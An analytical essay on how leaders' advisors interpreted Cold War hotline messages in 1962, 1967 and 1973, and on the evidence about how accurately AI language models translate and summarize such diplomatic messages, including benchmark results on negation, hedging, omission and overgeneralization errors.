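A messenger brought Khrushchev's first letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October, according to the embassy's *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). In *October 27, 1962*, Bundy and Blight (1987) describe this private letter as a vague offer to withdraw the missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. In the second letter, which Moscow made public the next day, Khrushchev also wanted the American Jupiter missiles out of Turkey. Kennedy secretly taped his advisors' discussion of the two letters, and Bundy, one of those advisors, later transcribed the tape.

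Kennedy's advisors first heard of Khrushchev's second letter when Kennedy read out a one-line news summary saying that Khrushchev had told him "yesterday" he would trade the Cuban missiles for the Turkish ones. Someone asked whether Khrushchev had really said that. Kennedy asked whether the offer was in the letter they had received on Friday, and Rusk sent someone to check whether the news agencies had the same letter. Kennedy guessed correctly that there might be another one. A president who had seen only a summary of Friday's letter might have concluded that his staff had left out the most important demand.

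The two letters contradicted each other less than the Americans thought. Bundy told Kennedy it was "very odd" for Khrushchev to change terms he had set out the night before in a long letter and an "urgent appeal". The "urgent appeal" was the supposed offer from Feklisov's lunch with John Scali. The advisors had used that false offer to interpret a vague letter, and then wondered why Khrushchev had gone back on it. Blight still treated the lunch as a Soviet approach in his 1987 notes to the transcript.

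They also tried to guess who was behind each letter. Bundy thought there had been "an overruling in Moscow". Thompson said Khrushchev had written the first letter himself and sent it without clearance, so his colleagues may not have known about it. Someone else suggested the private letter was the real offer and the public one was meant to add pressure. Thompson also wondered whether Khrushchev had noticed a remark about the Turkish missiles by Bruno Kreisky, the Austrian foreign minister, and taken it for an American hint.

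These guesses called for different replies. If Khrushchev's colleagues had overruled him, his first offer probably no longer stood, but if the public letter was only for show, the offer was still open. There was little evidence for either. Khrushchev begins *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962* by praising Kennedy's concern for peace, which doesn't sound like hard-liners taking over. The Kreisky theory may have come closest, since Khrushchev was probably responding to what looked like American hints, although the more important ones had reached him through Bolshakov.

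Kennedy was less interested in who had written what. He said that the public letter was the latest Soviet position and that most people would think the trade fair. Because Khrushchev had made the demand in public, Kennedy didn't believe he would remove the missiles without getting something in Turkey.

Thompson, who had known Khrushchev while ambassador in Moscow, told Kennedy, "I don't agree, Mr. President." He thought Khrushchev mainly needed to say "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion", and could drop his demand about Turkey. He also pointed out that even the public letter blamed the whole crisis on the American threat to Cuba, so a promise not to invade would remove Khrushchev's stated reason for having the missiles there. This advice did not depend on any theory about who had written the letters.

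That evening Kennedy answered the first letter. In *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962), he welcomed Khrushchev's wish for a settlement but insisted that work on the missile bases stop first. The tactic became known as the Trollope ploy, after an Anthony Trollope scene in which a young woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. History News Network describes a long argument over who thought of it. Theodore Sorensen at first credited the president, Robert Kennedy credited himself in his memoir, and others have named Thompson or Bundy. On the tape Bundy suggests a similar idea early on, but Thompson gave Kennedy a reason to think it would work.

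Khrushchev agreed the next day to withdraw the missiles, and he seems to have decided this before he learned of the secret concession on Turkey. This supports Thompson's judgment, although Khrushchev was also afraid of an American attack. According to Bundy and Blight, Kennedy seems never to have quite believed that the promise not to invade would be enough. He sent his brother to offer Dobrynin the removal of the missiles in Turkey as well, which was prudent, since Thompson could have been wrong and the alternative was an attack on Cuba.

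### Checking the Russian

Thompson was in the White House again on 10 June 1967, when Kosygin threatened to act if Israel did not stop its offensive in Syria. This time Thompson went back to the verbatim text.

Two American records describe how the translation was checked. Richard Helms told Saunders that after someone read out the English translation, Thompson looked at the Russian to confirm that the word "military" was really part of the threat. Thompson told Davis that he had checked it himself. The accounts aren't fully independent, because Davis knew what Helms had said and Thompson had the hotline messages in front of him to refresh his memory. But they agree, and neither Helms nor Thompson had an obvious reason to invent the story, so it is very probably true.

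He had good reason to check, because presidents often acted on a hurried translation. The Jewish Virtual Library reprints the times for a message that Kosygin sent two days earlier, at 9:48 a.m. Washington time. A translator had a sight translation ready at 10:28, and Johnson received the message three minutes later. The official translation was not ready until 12:35. If the official translation of the 10 June threat took as long, it would have been ready at about 11:35, after Johnson had sent two replies.

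The advisors could confirm from the Russian text that Kosygin had mentioned military action, but to judge whether he meant it, they needed to know what Moscow cared about and what was happening in Syria. Thompson thought the Soviets were far more sensitive about Syria than about Egypt, which made the threat more believable and suggested it had a limited aim. Helms tried to find out whether the Israelis were advancing, as Kosygin complained, partly by contacting friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus. If they were, Kosygin's message was easier to understand as an attempt to rescue an ally than as a pretext.

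### Brezhnev's letter of 24 October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and by the 24th the Security Council had twice called for a cease-fire that Israel was not observing. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Richard Nixon over the hotline on the 23rd (*Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, 1973). At ten p.m. on the 24th, the White House received another letter from him, this time through Dobrynin.

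In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (1973), Brezhnev complained that Israel was still seizing territory and had fought its way into the city of Suez. He proposed that the Soviet Union and the United States urgently send troops to Egypt together. If Nixon found it impossible to act jointly, he wrote, Moscow would face "the necessity urgently to consider the question of taking appropriate steps unilaterally". He also said he valued his understanding with Nixon, called joint action a good example of cooperation for peace, and asked for an immediate reply.

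Taken literally, Brezhnev's threat was only to consider steps he didn't name, but governments often phrase threats this way. Since he had just proposed sending Soviet and American troops together, the "steps" most naturally meant sending Soviet troops alone. The Americans also knew that the Soviet Union had put airborne divisions on alert.

Twenty minutes after the letter arrived, Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, discussed it by phone with Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff. They agreed that Moscow was exploiting Watergate, the scandal that threatened to end Nixon's presidency. "I don't think they would have taken on a functioning President," Kissinger said.

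Kissinger may have been partly right, but Kosygin had sent Johnson a blunter threat in 1967, when nobody was trying to impeach Johnson. Brezhnev's letter was therefore poor evidence for the Watergate theory, since he might well have sent it to a strong president too. He had also given his own reason for it, Israel's advance. The choice between these explanations affected the reply. Washington needed to look strong to deter Brezhnev if he was testing a weak president, but it needed to restrain Israel if he thought Washington was letting its ally break an agreed cease-fire.

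At 10:30 senior officials met at the White House without Nixon. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), Nixon says he had told Haig and Kissinger to meet and plan "a firm reaction", though he had an obvious motive for showing that he was in charge. According to the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, the officials approved a message meant to get Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, to withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops. The National Security Archive records that the United States put its forces on DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness, in the early morning of 25 October. Nixon's written reply reached the Soviet embassy at 5:40 a.m. His advisors had interpreted the letter and, at least while he was out of the room, decided how to respond.

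Kissinger and Nixon both later described the letter as one of the gravest Soviet challenges in years. Kissinger found even the greeting, "Mr. President", peremptory. Brezhnev wrote "Dear Mr. President" the next day, so the difference may have been deliberate. But a greeting is weak evidence of intent, as the "Comrade Kosygin" mix-up of 1967 showed.

On 27 October, Nixon explained the American reaction in *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*. He quoted Brezhnev's alarming sentence about unilateral steps but left out the friendlier ones that followed it. He also misquoted the sentence, writing "act promptly with us" instead of "act jointly with us". This was probably a copying mistake, but it turned a warning about what would happen if Washington refused to cooperate into one about what would happen if it was slow. Nixon also repeated the sentence "It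 is necessary to adhere without delay", which hardly makes sense in English. Brezhnev probably meant that they had to act without delay.

Summaries have made the letter sound even more definite. The Nixon Foundation writes that Brezhnev was willing to send peacekeeping forces unilaterally if the United States refused to send any. This is a reasonable guess at what he meant, but a leader who heard only that version wouldn't know it was a guess. A summary written by an aide or by software can easily remove the sender's hedging in this way.

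The Soviet records don't settle whether the letter was a threat. In *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (1973), Dobrynin describes delivering Brezhnev's next letter to Kissinger on 25 October, just after Kissinger gave a press conference. He puts the words "threat of unilateral action" in quotation marks, as though the threat were an American idea, but he may only have been quoting Kissinger. The document also bears a June 1974 date, so he may have written or revised it with hindsight.

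In that letter Brezhnev said he had sent 70 people to Egypt to monitor the cease-fire, and agreed to work with American observers. Kissinger was visibly pleased and admitted he had not been completely sure Brezhnev would respond this way. The alert may have changed Brezhnev's mind if he had planned to send troops, but he might have written much the same letter without it if he had only wanted Washington to restrain Israel. His cooperation therefore doesn't prove that Kissinger and Nixon had read him correctly.

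Knowing the rival did not guarantee a careful reading. Kissinger had negotiated with the Soviet leaders in Moscow days earlier and knew Dobrynin very well, but he and Haig had settled on an explanation before the meeting began. Thompson's advantage in 1962 and 1967 was partly that he used his knowledge to question what others in the room assumed and to check it against the wording of the messages.

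### What officials could practice

The communication scholars Bryan Taylor and Hamilton Bean argue in *Close Calls* (2022) that hotline planners have too simple an idea of communication. They say planners treat it as information passing between two points, where the sender puts a meaning into words and the recipient takes it out again. On this view, the main dangers are noise on the line and faulty decoding. Taylor and Bean prefer to think of meaning as something the two sides work out together in a particular situation.

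Taylor and Bean's criticism fits 1973 well. Officials in Washington could reread Brezhnev's sentence as often as they liked, but the words didn't settle what he intended. The criticism fits 1967 less well, because Thompson first had to determine whether the English matched the Russian, which is a question of transmission. A channel has to deliver the right words before anyone can argue about what they mean, and Taylor and Bean accept that the engineers' view has its uses.

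They also think that planners' preference for formal written messages may exclude useful parts of conversation, such as improvising, learning about each other quickly and building trust. They recommend testing new hotline designs in simulated exchanges and training officials in these skills, but say little about what the training would contain. Making a channel more like conversation also has a drawback, since Thompson could check Kosygin's threat only because it was in writing.

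Leaders can also talk about the communication itself, as Nixon did on 27 October when he told Brezhnev how Washington had taken his words. By then the alert was two days old. Nixon could have asked Brezhnev on the night of the 24th whether "appropriate steps" meant troops. Brezhnev might have lied or stayed vague, but if he had meant something less, the question would have given him an easy way to say so. Washington could have taken precautions while it waited for his answer.

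Some precautions need no new technology. Staff can give the leader the full text along with any summary, and have someone who reads the original language check the most important phrase before the leader replies. Advisors can say which parts of their interpretation come from the message and which from what they already believed. They can also ask whether the rival would have written the same thing if their theory were wrong, a question Kissinger's remark about a functioning president called for.

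Officials could practice interpreting messages in exercises where one team writes an ambiguous message and the other interprets it and replies under time pressure. The writers would then reveal what they had meant, which is feedback advisors rarely get from real crises. Twenty-five years after the missile crisis, Blight still could not explain why Khrushchev had sent two different letters.

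## How far can machine translation be trusted with diplomatic messages?

Llewellyn Thompson could check Kosygin's threat in 1967 because he read Russian. Many advisors can't read the other side's language, and translators who can work quickly in a crisis are scarce. AI language models can now draft a translation in seconds, and for ordinary text in widely spoken languages the draft is usually good. But they still occasionally make serious mistakes, often in sentences that read well, and the meaning of a crisis message may depend on a single word.

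### What governments use

The best-documented government tool is StateChat, a chatbot that the US State Department introduced in 2024. It had over 62,000 users by June 2026, at 98% of American diplomatic posts, according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* (2026). The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* reports that staff use it to save time on research and on drafting cables, and that the department produced about 6,300 cables a day in 2023.

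The State Department also uses AI for translation. In June 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said diplomats could already use it to translate and synthesize foreign news, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Blinken spotlights role of AI in diplomacy* (2024). The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), the department's guide for other agencies, describes an earlier project that translated and extracted data from more than 115,000 documents, partly to keep track of leases.

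These accounts contain no evidence that AI handles messages on a leaders' hotline. StateChat is allowed to process sensitive but not classified information, and a crisis message to a president would almost certainly be classified. A government could use other tools on secret networks without announcing it. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) warns that the assistants American diplomats have built for themselves, some of them on StateChat, "are not for high-stakes use".

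Governments can also change the model for reasons unrelated to translation. In early 2026 the State Department switched StateChat from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) also reports that the chatbot's data then went back only as far as May 2024. A translator who had learned which mistakes to expect from Claude would have had to learn which to expect from GPT-4.1.

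Armed forces are trying machine translation too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's opinion article *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* reports that NATO introduced limited AI translation between English and French in September 2023. The US Army has sought translation software for less common Indo-Pacific languages.

### Why a bad translation can read well

A language model writes a translation one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it estimates how probable every possible next token is, given the source text and the part of the translation it has already written. The probability of a whole translation is the product of these estimates:

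P(translation | source) = P(token 1 | source) × P(token 2 | source, token 1) × …

A translation model learns word probabilities from an enormous amount of text, so it is very good at producing sentences that sound natural. But no separate step checks that the translation means the same as the source. If the model drops the "not" from "we will not act", the result is still fluent English.

A leader who can't read the original message can easily miss a mistake in a fluent translation. Older programs that followed hand-written grammar rules often produced garbled sentences when they failed, so readers could at least see that something was wrong.

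### Errors that would matter in a crisis

Researchers have collected examples of many kinds of translation error, though few come from diplomacy. For the largest recent collection, *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), contributors submitted 3,456 passages in 109 languages that most leading models translated badly.

One test item is a line of Latin, *Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris*. Depending on where the reader pauses, it tells a soldier either that he will return and never die in war, or that he will never return and will die in war. The item's contributor wanted a German translation that kept both readings, but most models added commas that left only the one in which he returns. Diplomats often write ambiguous sentences on purpose, as Brezhnev may have done in 1973 when he mentioned "appropriate steps". If a translation keeps only one reading, the leader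 who receives it won't know that the original had another.

Translations can also get negations and units of measurement wrong. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists mistakes in translated versions of an exam for language models. One question had "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" as separate answers, but the Slovenian version added a "not" to the first, which made the two identical. A Danish version of a legal question changed a 200-acre tract to 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. In a hotline message, a negation error could turn a reassurance into a threat, and a unit error could make a fleet seem much closer to the coast than it was.

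A translation can also change how certain or forceful a statement is. Turkish has a suffix that marks information as uncertain, and Zouhar and colleagues note that English needs an extra word to express that uncertainty. If the translation omits that word, a leader who wrote that a plane had apparently crossed his border would seem to be making a firm accusation. In another of their examples, one model turned the torrential rain in a Hausa sentence into rain that "falls in patches".

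Much of the force of a diplomatic warning depends on the modal verbs "may", "will" and "must", which seldom have exact equivalents in other languages. The Russian *dolzhen* can mean that someone must do something, should do it or is due to do it. Nouns cause similar problems. *From Cold War Miscommunication to Modern Language Mediation* (Temirbayev, 2025) reports that during the arms talks of 1969–72, words such as "freeze" and "limit" left negotiators unsure whether a proposal meant a maximum, a temporary halt or a flexible cap.

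Conditions matter just as much. Without its "if", Brezhnev's 1973 sentence about acting alone would have sounded much more like a decision.

Threats and courtesies often depend on convention, which makes them hard to translate word for word. One model translated a Greek expression for a disaster as "Cry me a river", which added scorn. Most models turned a Korean shopkeeper's polite word for an elderly customer into "Grandma", as if the two were related. Similar errors in a diplomatic message could change how determined a government sounds. Germany's message to Russia in 1876 contained a delicately worded warning, which a softer translation might have hidden. A blunter translation might have started a quarrel.

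It is hard to say how common these errors are. Zouhar and colleagues sort their examples by what makes them difficult, such as metaphor, slang or words with several meanings, but have no separate categories for negation, conditions or modal verbs.

### Good averages and rare failures

The best machine translation systems do very well on ordinary text. The Conference on Machine Translation runs a yearly competition in which human judges mark errors and score each translation out of 100. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) reports that in the 2024 competition the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and that the top systems made hardly any errors from English into Spanish. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The 2026 test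 is considerably harder. *North Small Translate* (2026), which presents a new translation model, also had people judge another strong system on both the 2024 and 2026 tests, and found the 2024 set "nearly solved" for major languages but not the 2026 one.

Zouhar and colleagues wanted to measure failures instead of averages. For each passage, a contributor wrote a correct translation and one or more rules that any good translation must satisfy. In one English sentence, two nurses share the men's 100-meter world record, so a Czech translation must not use the usual feminine word for nurses. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it. AI checkers tested each translation against the rules, and 22 people who knew both languages rated a sample of 317 passages, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

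| Translator | Passages that met every rule | Human rating before seeing the rules (out of 100) | Human rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 90–100% | 81 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 77 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 12–22% | 61 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 3–10% | 53 | 40 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 39 | 28 |

The ranges show the results from six different checkers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which StateChat had used until early 2026, managed 5–9%.

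These figures greatly understate how well the models do on everyday text, because a passage qualified only if at least eight of the ten models on the contributors' website failed it. The human scores are also inflated, since the same person wrote the translation and the rules. Most of the passages are short and informal, and few are in some of the languages that matter for hotlines. Only 51 have Russian on one side, compared with 288 for Chinese.

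The human ratings are more worrying than the pass rates. Raters fluent in both languages saw a gap of only 4 points between Gemini's translations and the human ones, but it grew to 23 points once they had rules for what to look for. Some of them may have adopted the contributors' view of which details mattered. Even so, a translator with ten minutes to check a smooth machine draft would not have those rules.

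A small error rate also adds up over a crisis. Johnson and Kosygin's 19 messages in June 1967 came to very roughly 2,500 words, or about 125 sentences. If a system makes a serious error in one sentence out of 200, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one serious error in the whole exchange is 1 − 0.995¹²⁵, or about 47%. At one sentence in 1,000, it is about 12%. Nobody has measured the rate for such messages, and errors probably cluster in the difficult sentences, which may also be the important ones.

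No public test of machine translation on diplomatic messages appears to exist. The nearest evidence comes from other specialized writing. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts judged how three commercial models translated the ancient Greek of the physician Galen. The models usually preserved the general sense and the structure of the argument, but in some passages critical errors were common even in otherwise adequate translations. Technical terms were the main problem. Galen's Greek is much rarer than modern Russian or Chinese, so the error rate is weak evidence about hotlines. But a hotline message can also contain specialized terms, such as the name of an alert level, and if one were mistranslated, a leader could follow the argument and still misunderstand what the other side had done.

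### The human record

Human translators have made serious mistakes too. When the Allies demanded Japan's surrender in July 1945, Prime Minister Suzuki Kantaro answered reporters with the word *mokusatsu*. According to Chatham House, diplomats commonly used it to mean "no comment", but the Americans took it as silent contempt. Some writers blame this reading for the atomic bombings. Language experts dispute the case, and its effect on American decisions is unclear. Japan had not accepted the terms on either reading, so a better translation might have changed nothing.

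Khrushchev's 1956 remark "We will bury you" is a doubtful example of mistranslation. Temirbayev says that Khrushchev meant communism would outlast capitalism, while many in the West heard a nuclear threat. But the English is a literal translation of the Russian, and the interpreter could have made it milder only by guessing what Khrushchev meant. Temirbayev also blames the remark for higher military spending, but it is hard to believe that one phrase had this effect when Americans had plenty of other reasons to fear the Soviet Union.

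In the 2000s, American analysts searched Chinese military writings for signs that Beijing might abandon its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Chatham House reports that poor translation and a habit of treating unreliable news stories as official policy led to a false assumption that China had secretly changed the promise. The analysts already distrusted the promise, so the translations probably reinforced their suspicion rather than creating it.

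Interpreters also sometimes slant what they translate. In Vietnam, local interpreters altered translations to avoid upsetting their American employers, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. So it is fair to compare a machine with a tired or nervous human translator, who may also be the only one available.

### What a machine could add

The strongest argument for machine translation is speed. In June 1967, American translators took 40 minutes to produce just a first version of one of Kosygin's messages. A model could give the president a rough idea of the message almost at once, which would help him decide whom to call into the room.

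Linguists are also in short supply. In 2016 the British armed forces had fewer than 500 people with a professional command of a foreign language, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, the former diplomat Slunkin (2025) expects that AI could replace written translators and simultaneous interpreters within a few years, although rarer languages still need closer oversight.

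A machine could instead act as a second reader of a human translation. Results from Zouhar and colleagues suggest that it would be useful only for checking problems that a person had already pointed out, because the models rarely identified them on their own. When the translating models were given the contributors' rules, the average share of passages that met every rule rose from 7% to 90%. Rules that the models wrote themselves raised it only to 13%. When six models graded translations without the rules, all six gave Gemini's translations higher average scores than the human translations.

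A model could probably answer Thompson's 1967 question well, which was whether the Russian text really mentioned military action. A general request to look for mistakes would be much less reliable. Asking a second model wouldn't necessarily help, since three of the leading systems made the same mistake about the Czech nurses. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement even among human judges, and on some tasks the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

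The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues in an article that armed forces should hire and train more linguists instead. It says machine drafts can need as many as three corrections per sentence, and checking them uses up much of the time they save. It also quotes the head of the Israeli military intelligence language school, who said the war in Gaza had shown that it was wrong to believe technology could replace people in language work. The article is one-sided, and some of its evidence concerns speech or older systems, but it is right about the shortage of linguists. Only someone who reads the original language well can tell which phrase to question, and a government that relies on machines to save money on linguists will have fewer such people in a crisis.

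## What do language-model summaries lose or change?

A summary has to leave out parts of a message that a translation would try to keep. Leaders can usually read a short hotline message in full. But some messages are much longer, such as Khrushchev's first settlement offer in 1962, and a leader in a crisis also has to read cables, intelligence reports and news. AI language models can shorten all of this in seconds, and American diplomats already use them to summarize foreign news.

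A summary can leave out a greeting or a repeated complaint and still be faithful, but it must keep anything that would change what the leader does.

### Six ways a summary can go wrong

The faulty summaries in this table are invented examples of how each kind of error would change Brezhnev's letter of 24 October 1973, in which he proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt.

| Error | Faulty summary | What Brezhnev wrote |
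|---|---|---|
| Invention | Soviet troops will land within 48 hours. | He gave no date. |
| Omission | Moscow may act alone in Egypt. | He first proposed acting together. |
| Lost qualification | Moscow will act alone. | It would have to consider this if Nixon refused to act jointly. |
| Overgeneralization | Moscow will step in whenever Israel breaks a cease-fire. | He was writing about one cease-fire. |
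| Changed emphasis or tone | A furious Brezhnev confronts Nixon over Suez. | He complained about Suez, but also said he valued their understanding. |
| Wrong attribution | Ambassador Dobrynin warns that Moscow may act alone. | Dobrynin only delivered the warning. |

Errors in what a summary says are much easier to catch than omissions. An aide who doubts the 48 hours can check the letter, but if the summary leaves out the proposal to act together, nothing in it would make the aide suspicious.

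### How researchers measure faithfulness

The most direct way to check a summary is to have people compare it with the source, claim by claim. This is slow, and people easily miss omissions. Raters in the translation study by Zouhar and colleagues noticed many errors only after they had rules for what to look for. If researchers simply ask people which summary they prefer, smooth writing may also influence the choice.

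A faster method is an entailment check, in which a program estimates the probability that the source implies each sentence of the summary. *Faithful by Design* (2026) applied such a check to 1,800 clinical-trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A summary's score was the share of its sentences with a probability above 0.5. The score doesn't measure omissions, because a one-sentence summary gets 100% if that sentence is true.

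Researchers also use language models as judges, but a judge may ignore omissions too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions that developers gave a judge for checking AI-written clinical notes. The developers told it not to flag information that was in the transcript but missing from the note. This may be sensible, since every note leaves something out, but it means that a good score is weak evidence that the note is complete.

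Someone has to decide what belongs in a summary before its omissions can be found. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for checking hospital summaries, estimates whether each sentence of a patient's record matters and then whether the summary covers it. It learns what matters from clinicians' past summaries. A government would find this hard to copy for crisis messages because it has so few.

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary depends on a particular fact. They change that fact in the source and measure how much less probable the same summary becomes:

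change = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model gives to each token of the summary. For example, suppose someone changes "in the next few hours" in Kosygin's message to "in the next few weeks". If this doesn't lower ℓ, the summary probably doesn't mention the deadline.

They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, one with a chosen fact and one without it. Their method ranked a summary without the fact as more suspicious than one with it 76–83% of the time, depending on the model. The best other method they tried scored 64%, and guessing would give 50%. But their method also reacts when the source is only reworded, and when they corrected for this, its success rate fell to 59–62%. Someone also has to choose the fact beforehand.

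### Science and news

In the best-known study of overgeneralization, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped a quantity such as "many" or "75%", moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

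In one case, researchers found that a diabetes drug at specified doses worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

The table covers 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had broad conclusions. It gives the number of additional broad conclusions in each model's summaries.

| Model | Simple request | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
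|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Asking models for accuracy usually made their summaries worse, and nobody has established why. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models overgeneralize partly because human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during training. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews other research in which models tended to give decisive answers rather than express uncertainty.

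These figures overstate the number of serious errors because they include changes such as "did not increase" to "does not increase." But even a change of tense can matter in diplomacy. The recipient can check a report that "our bombers have not left their bases," while "our bombers do not leave their bases" sounds like a policy. Turning a finding into a recommendation is worse. A summary of a report that Soviet divisions were on alert might advise the president to raise his own forces' alert level.

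Peters and Chin-Yee also compared specialists' summaries of 100 medical articles, written for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*, with summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. The specialists had reason to be careful because they were writing for other doctors, but a university press office might have done no better than the models.

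The largest study of AI answers about news is by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in the summer of 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Some answers credited a broadcaster with an incorrect claim it hadn't made. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details.

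Gemini's answers had significant sourcing problems 72% of the time, much more often than the other assistants' answers, so the 45% isn't typical of every assistant. The EBU and BBC also report that, in the BBC's own part of the research, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% within the year. The assistants were answering questions about the news and had to find their own sources. When an aide gives a model a letter to summarize, the model already has its source, so these figures are weak evidence about how well it would do.

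### Do newer models do better?

No one appears to have published a repeat of the overgeneralization study on models from 2026. In the broadest recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated human summaries against those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, without knowing who had written which. The summarized texts included science news, very long documents and European Union laws.

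People ranked the human-written summaries higher 66–90% of the time, depending on the model. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, on a five-point scale. GPT and Claude scored slightly higher on coherence, which may explain why some earlier studies that asked only for an overall preference found models as good as people. The gaps are modest, and an average rating doesn't show how often a summary was dangerously wrong.

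Liu and colleagues also found that human writers add information that isn't in the source. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checkers counted all such additions as errors, but their scores recovered when checkers also accepted facts from other sources. Added background can help readers of a science article, but it can be a problem in a crisis, when a leader needs to distinguish the rival's words from an aide's theory.

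The best models seem to invent less than smaller ones. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without inventing or distorting anything. But omissions were common, and the larger models left out more than the smaller ones.

Summaries seem to lose qualifications especially easily. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos contained fewer of the conversational phrases speakers use to sound less certain. A summary of a phone call between two leaders could lose the same kinds of phrases.

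### When a summary changes the decision

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether a leader would decide differently after reading the whole text instead of a summary. The study used 300 sections of quarterly reports from large American companies and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each company's prospects were good, bad or neutral, first from the full text and then from a summary about 4–5% as long.

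The verdict changed for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls after GPT-5.4 mini summarized them. Some of this is noise, since the verdict also changed for 7.0% of the reports and 5.7% of the calls when the same model read the original twice. The summaries of the reports mostly kept the headline results and dropped caveats, comparisons and similar context, which made up 25% of the facts in the reports but only 9% of those in the summaries.

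Lee and colleagues then put missing facts back into the summaries that had changed a verdict on a report. Restoring the context brought back the original verdict in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of routine or random facts. Asking the summarizing model to keep caveats also reduced the share of changed verdicts on reports, from 31.5% to 21.2%.

The judges in this experiment were small models, and people might have noticed that something was missing. Some evidence suggests that summaries can change people's decisions too. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. But the researchers chose summaries that drastically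 changed the tone, and they used older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

Such drastic changes are rare in news. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tested similar models on news interviews and found that the tone changed in 22–26% of summaries. Nearly all of these changes were to or from neutral. Fewer than 1% of summaries turned a positive text negative or the reverse.

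Human summarizers also slant the news. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles that steered readers towards a particular interpretation. In one example, a human writer reported that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model described "a growing scandal over the sale of meat products that contain animals". Pastorino and Moosavi estimated that human writers framed about 53% of political stories this way. Nearly all the larger models, which were from the GPT-4 generation or older, did so more often.

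### Two summaries of Kosygin's threat

Kosygin's first hotline message of 10 June 1967 contained both a threat of military action and a request for Johnson's views. Here are two summaries of it, both constructed for illustration:

> Summary A: Kosygin warns that the Soviet Union will act on its own, by military means if necessary, unless the fighting stops in the next few hours. He says this may lead to a clash.

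> Summary B: Kosygin has written to the president about the fighting in the Middle East, which he wants to see stopped. He asks for the president's views.

Every sentence in both is defensible, so an entailment check should give each of them 100%.

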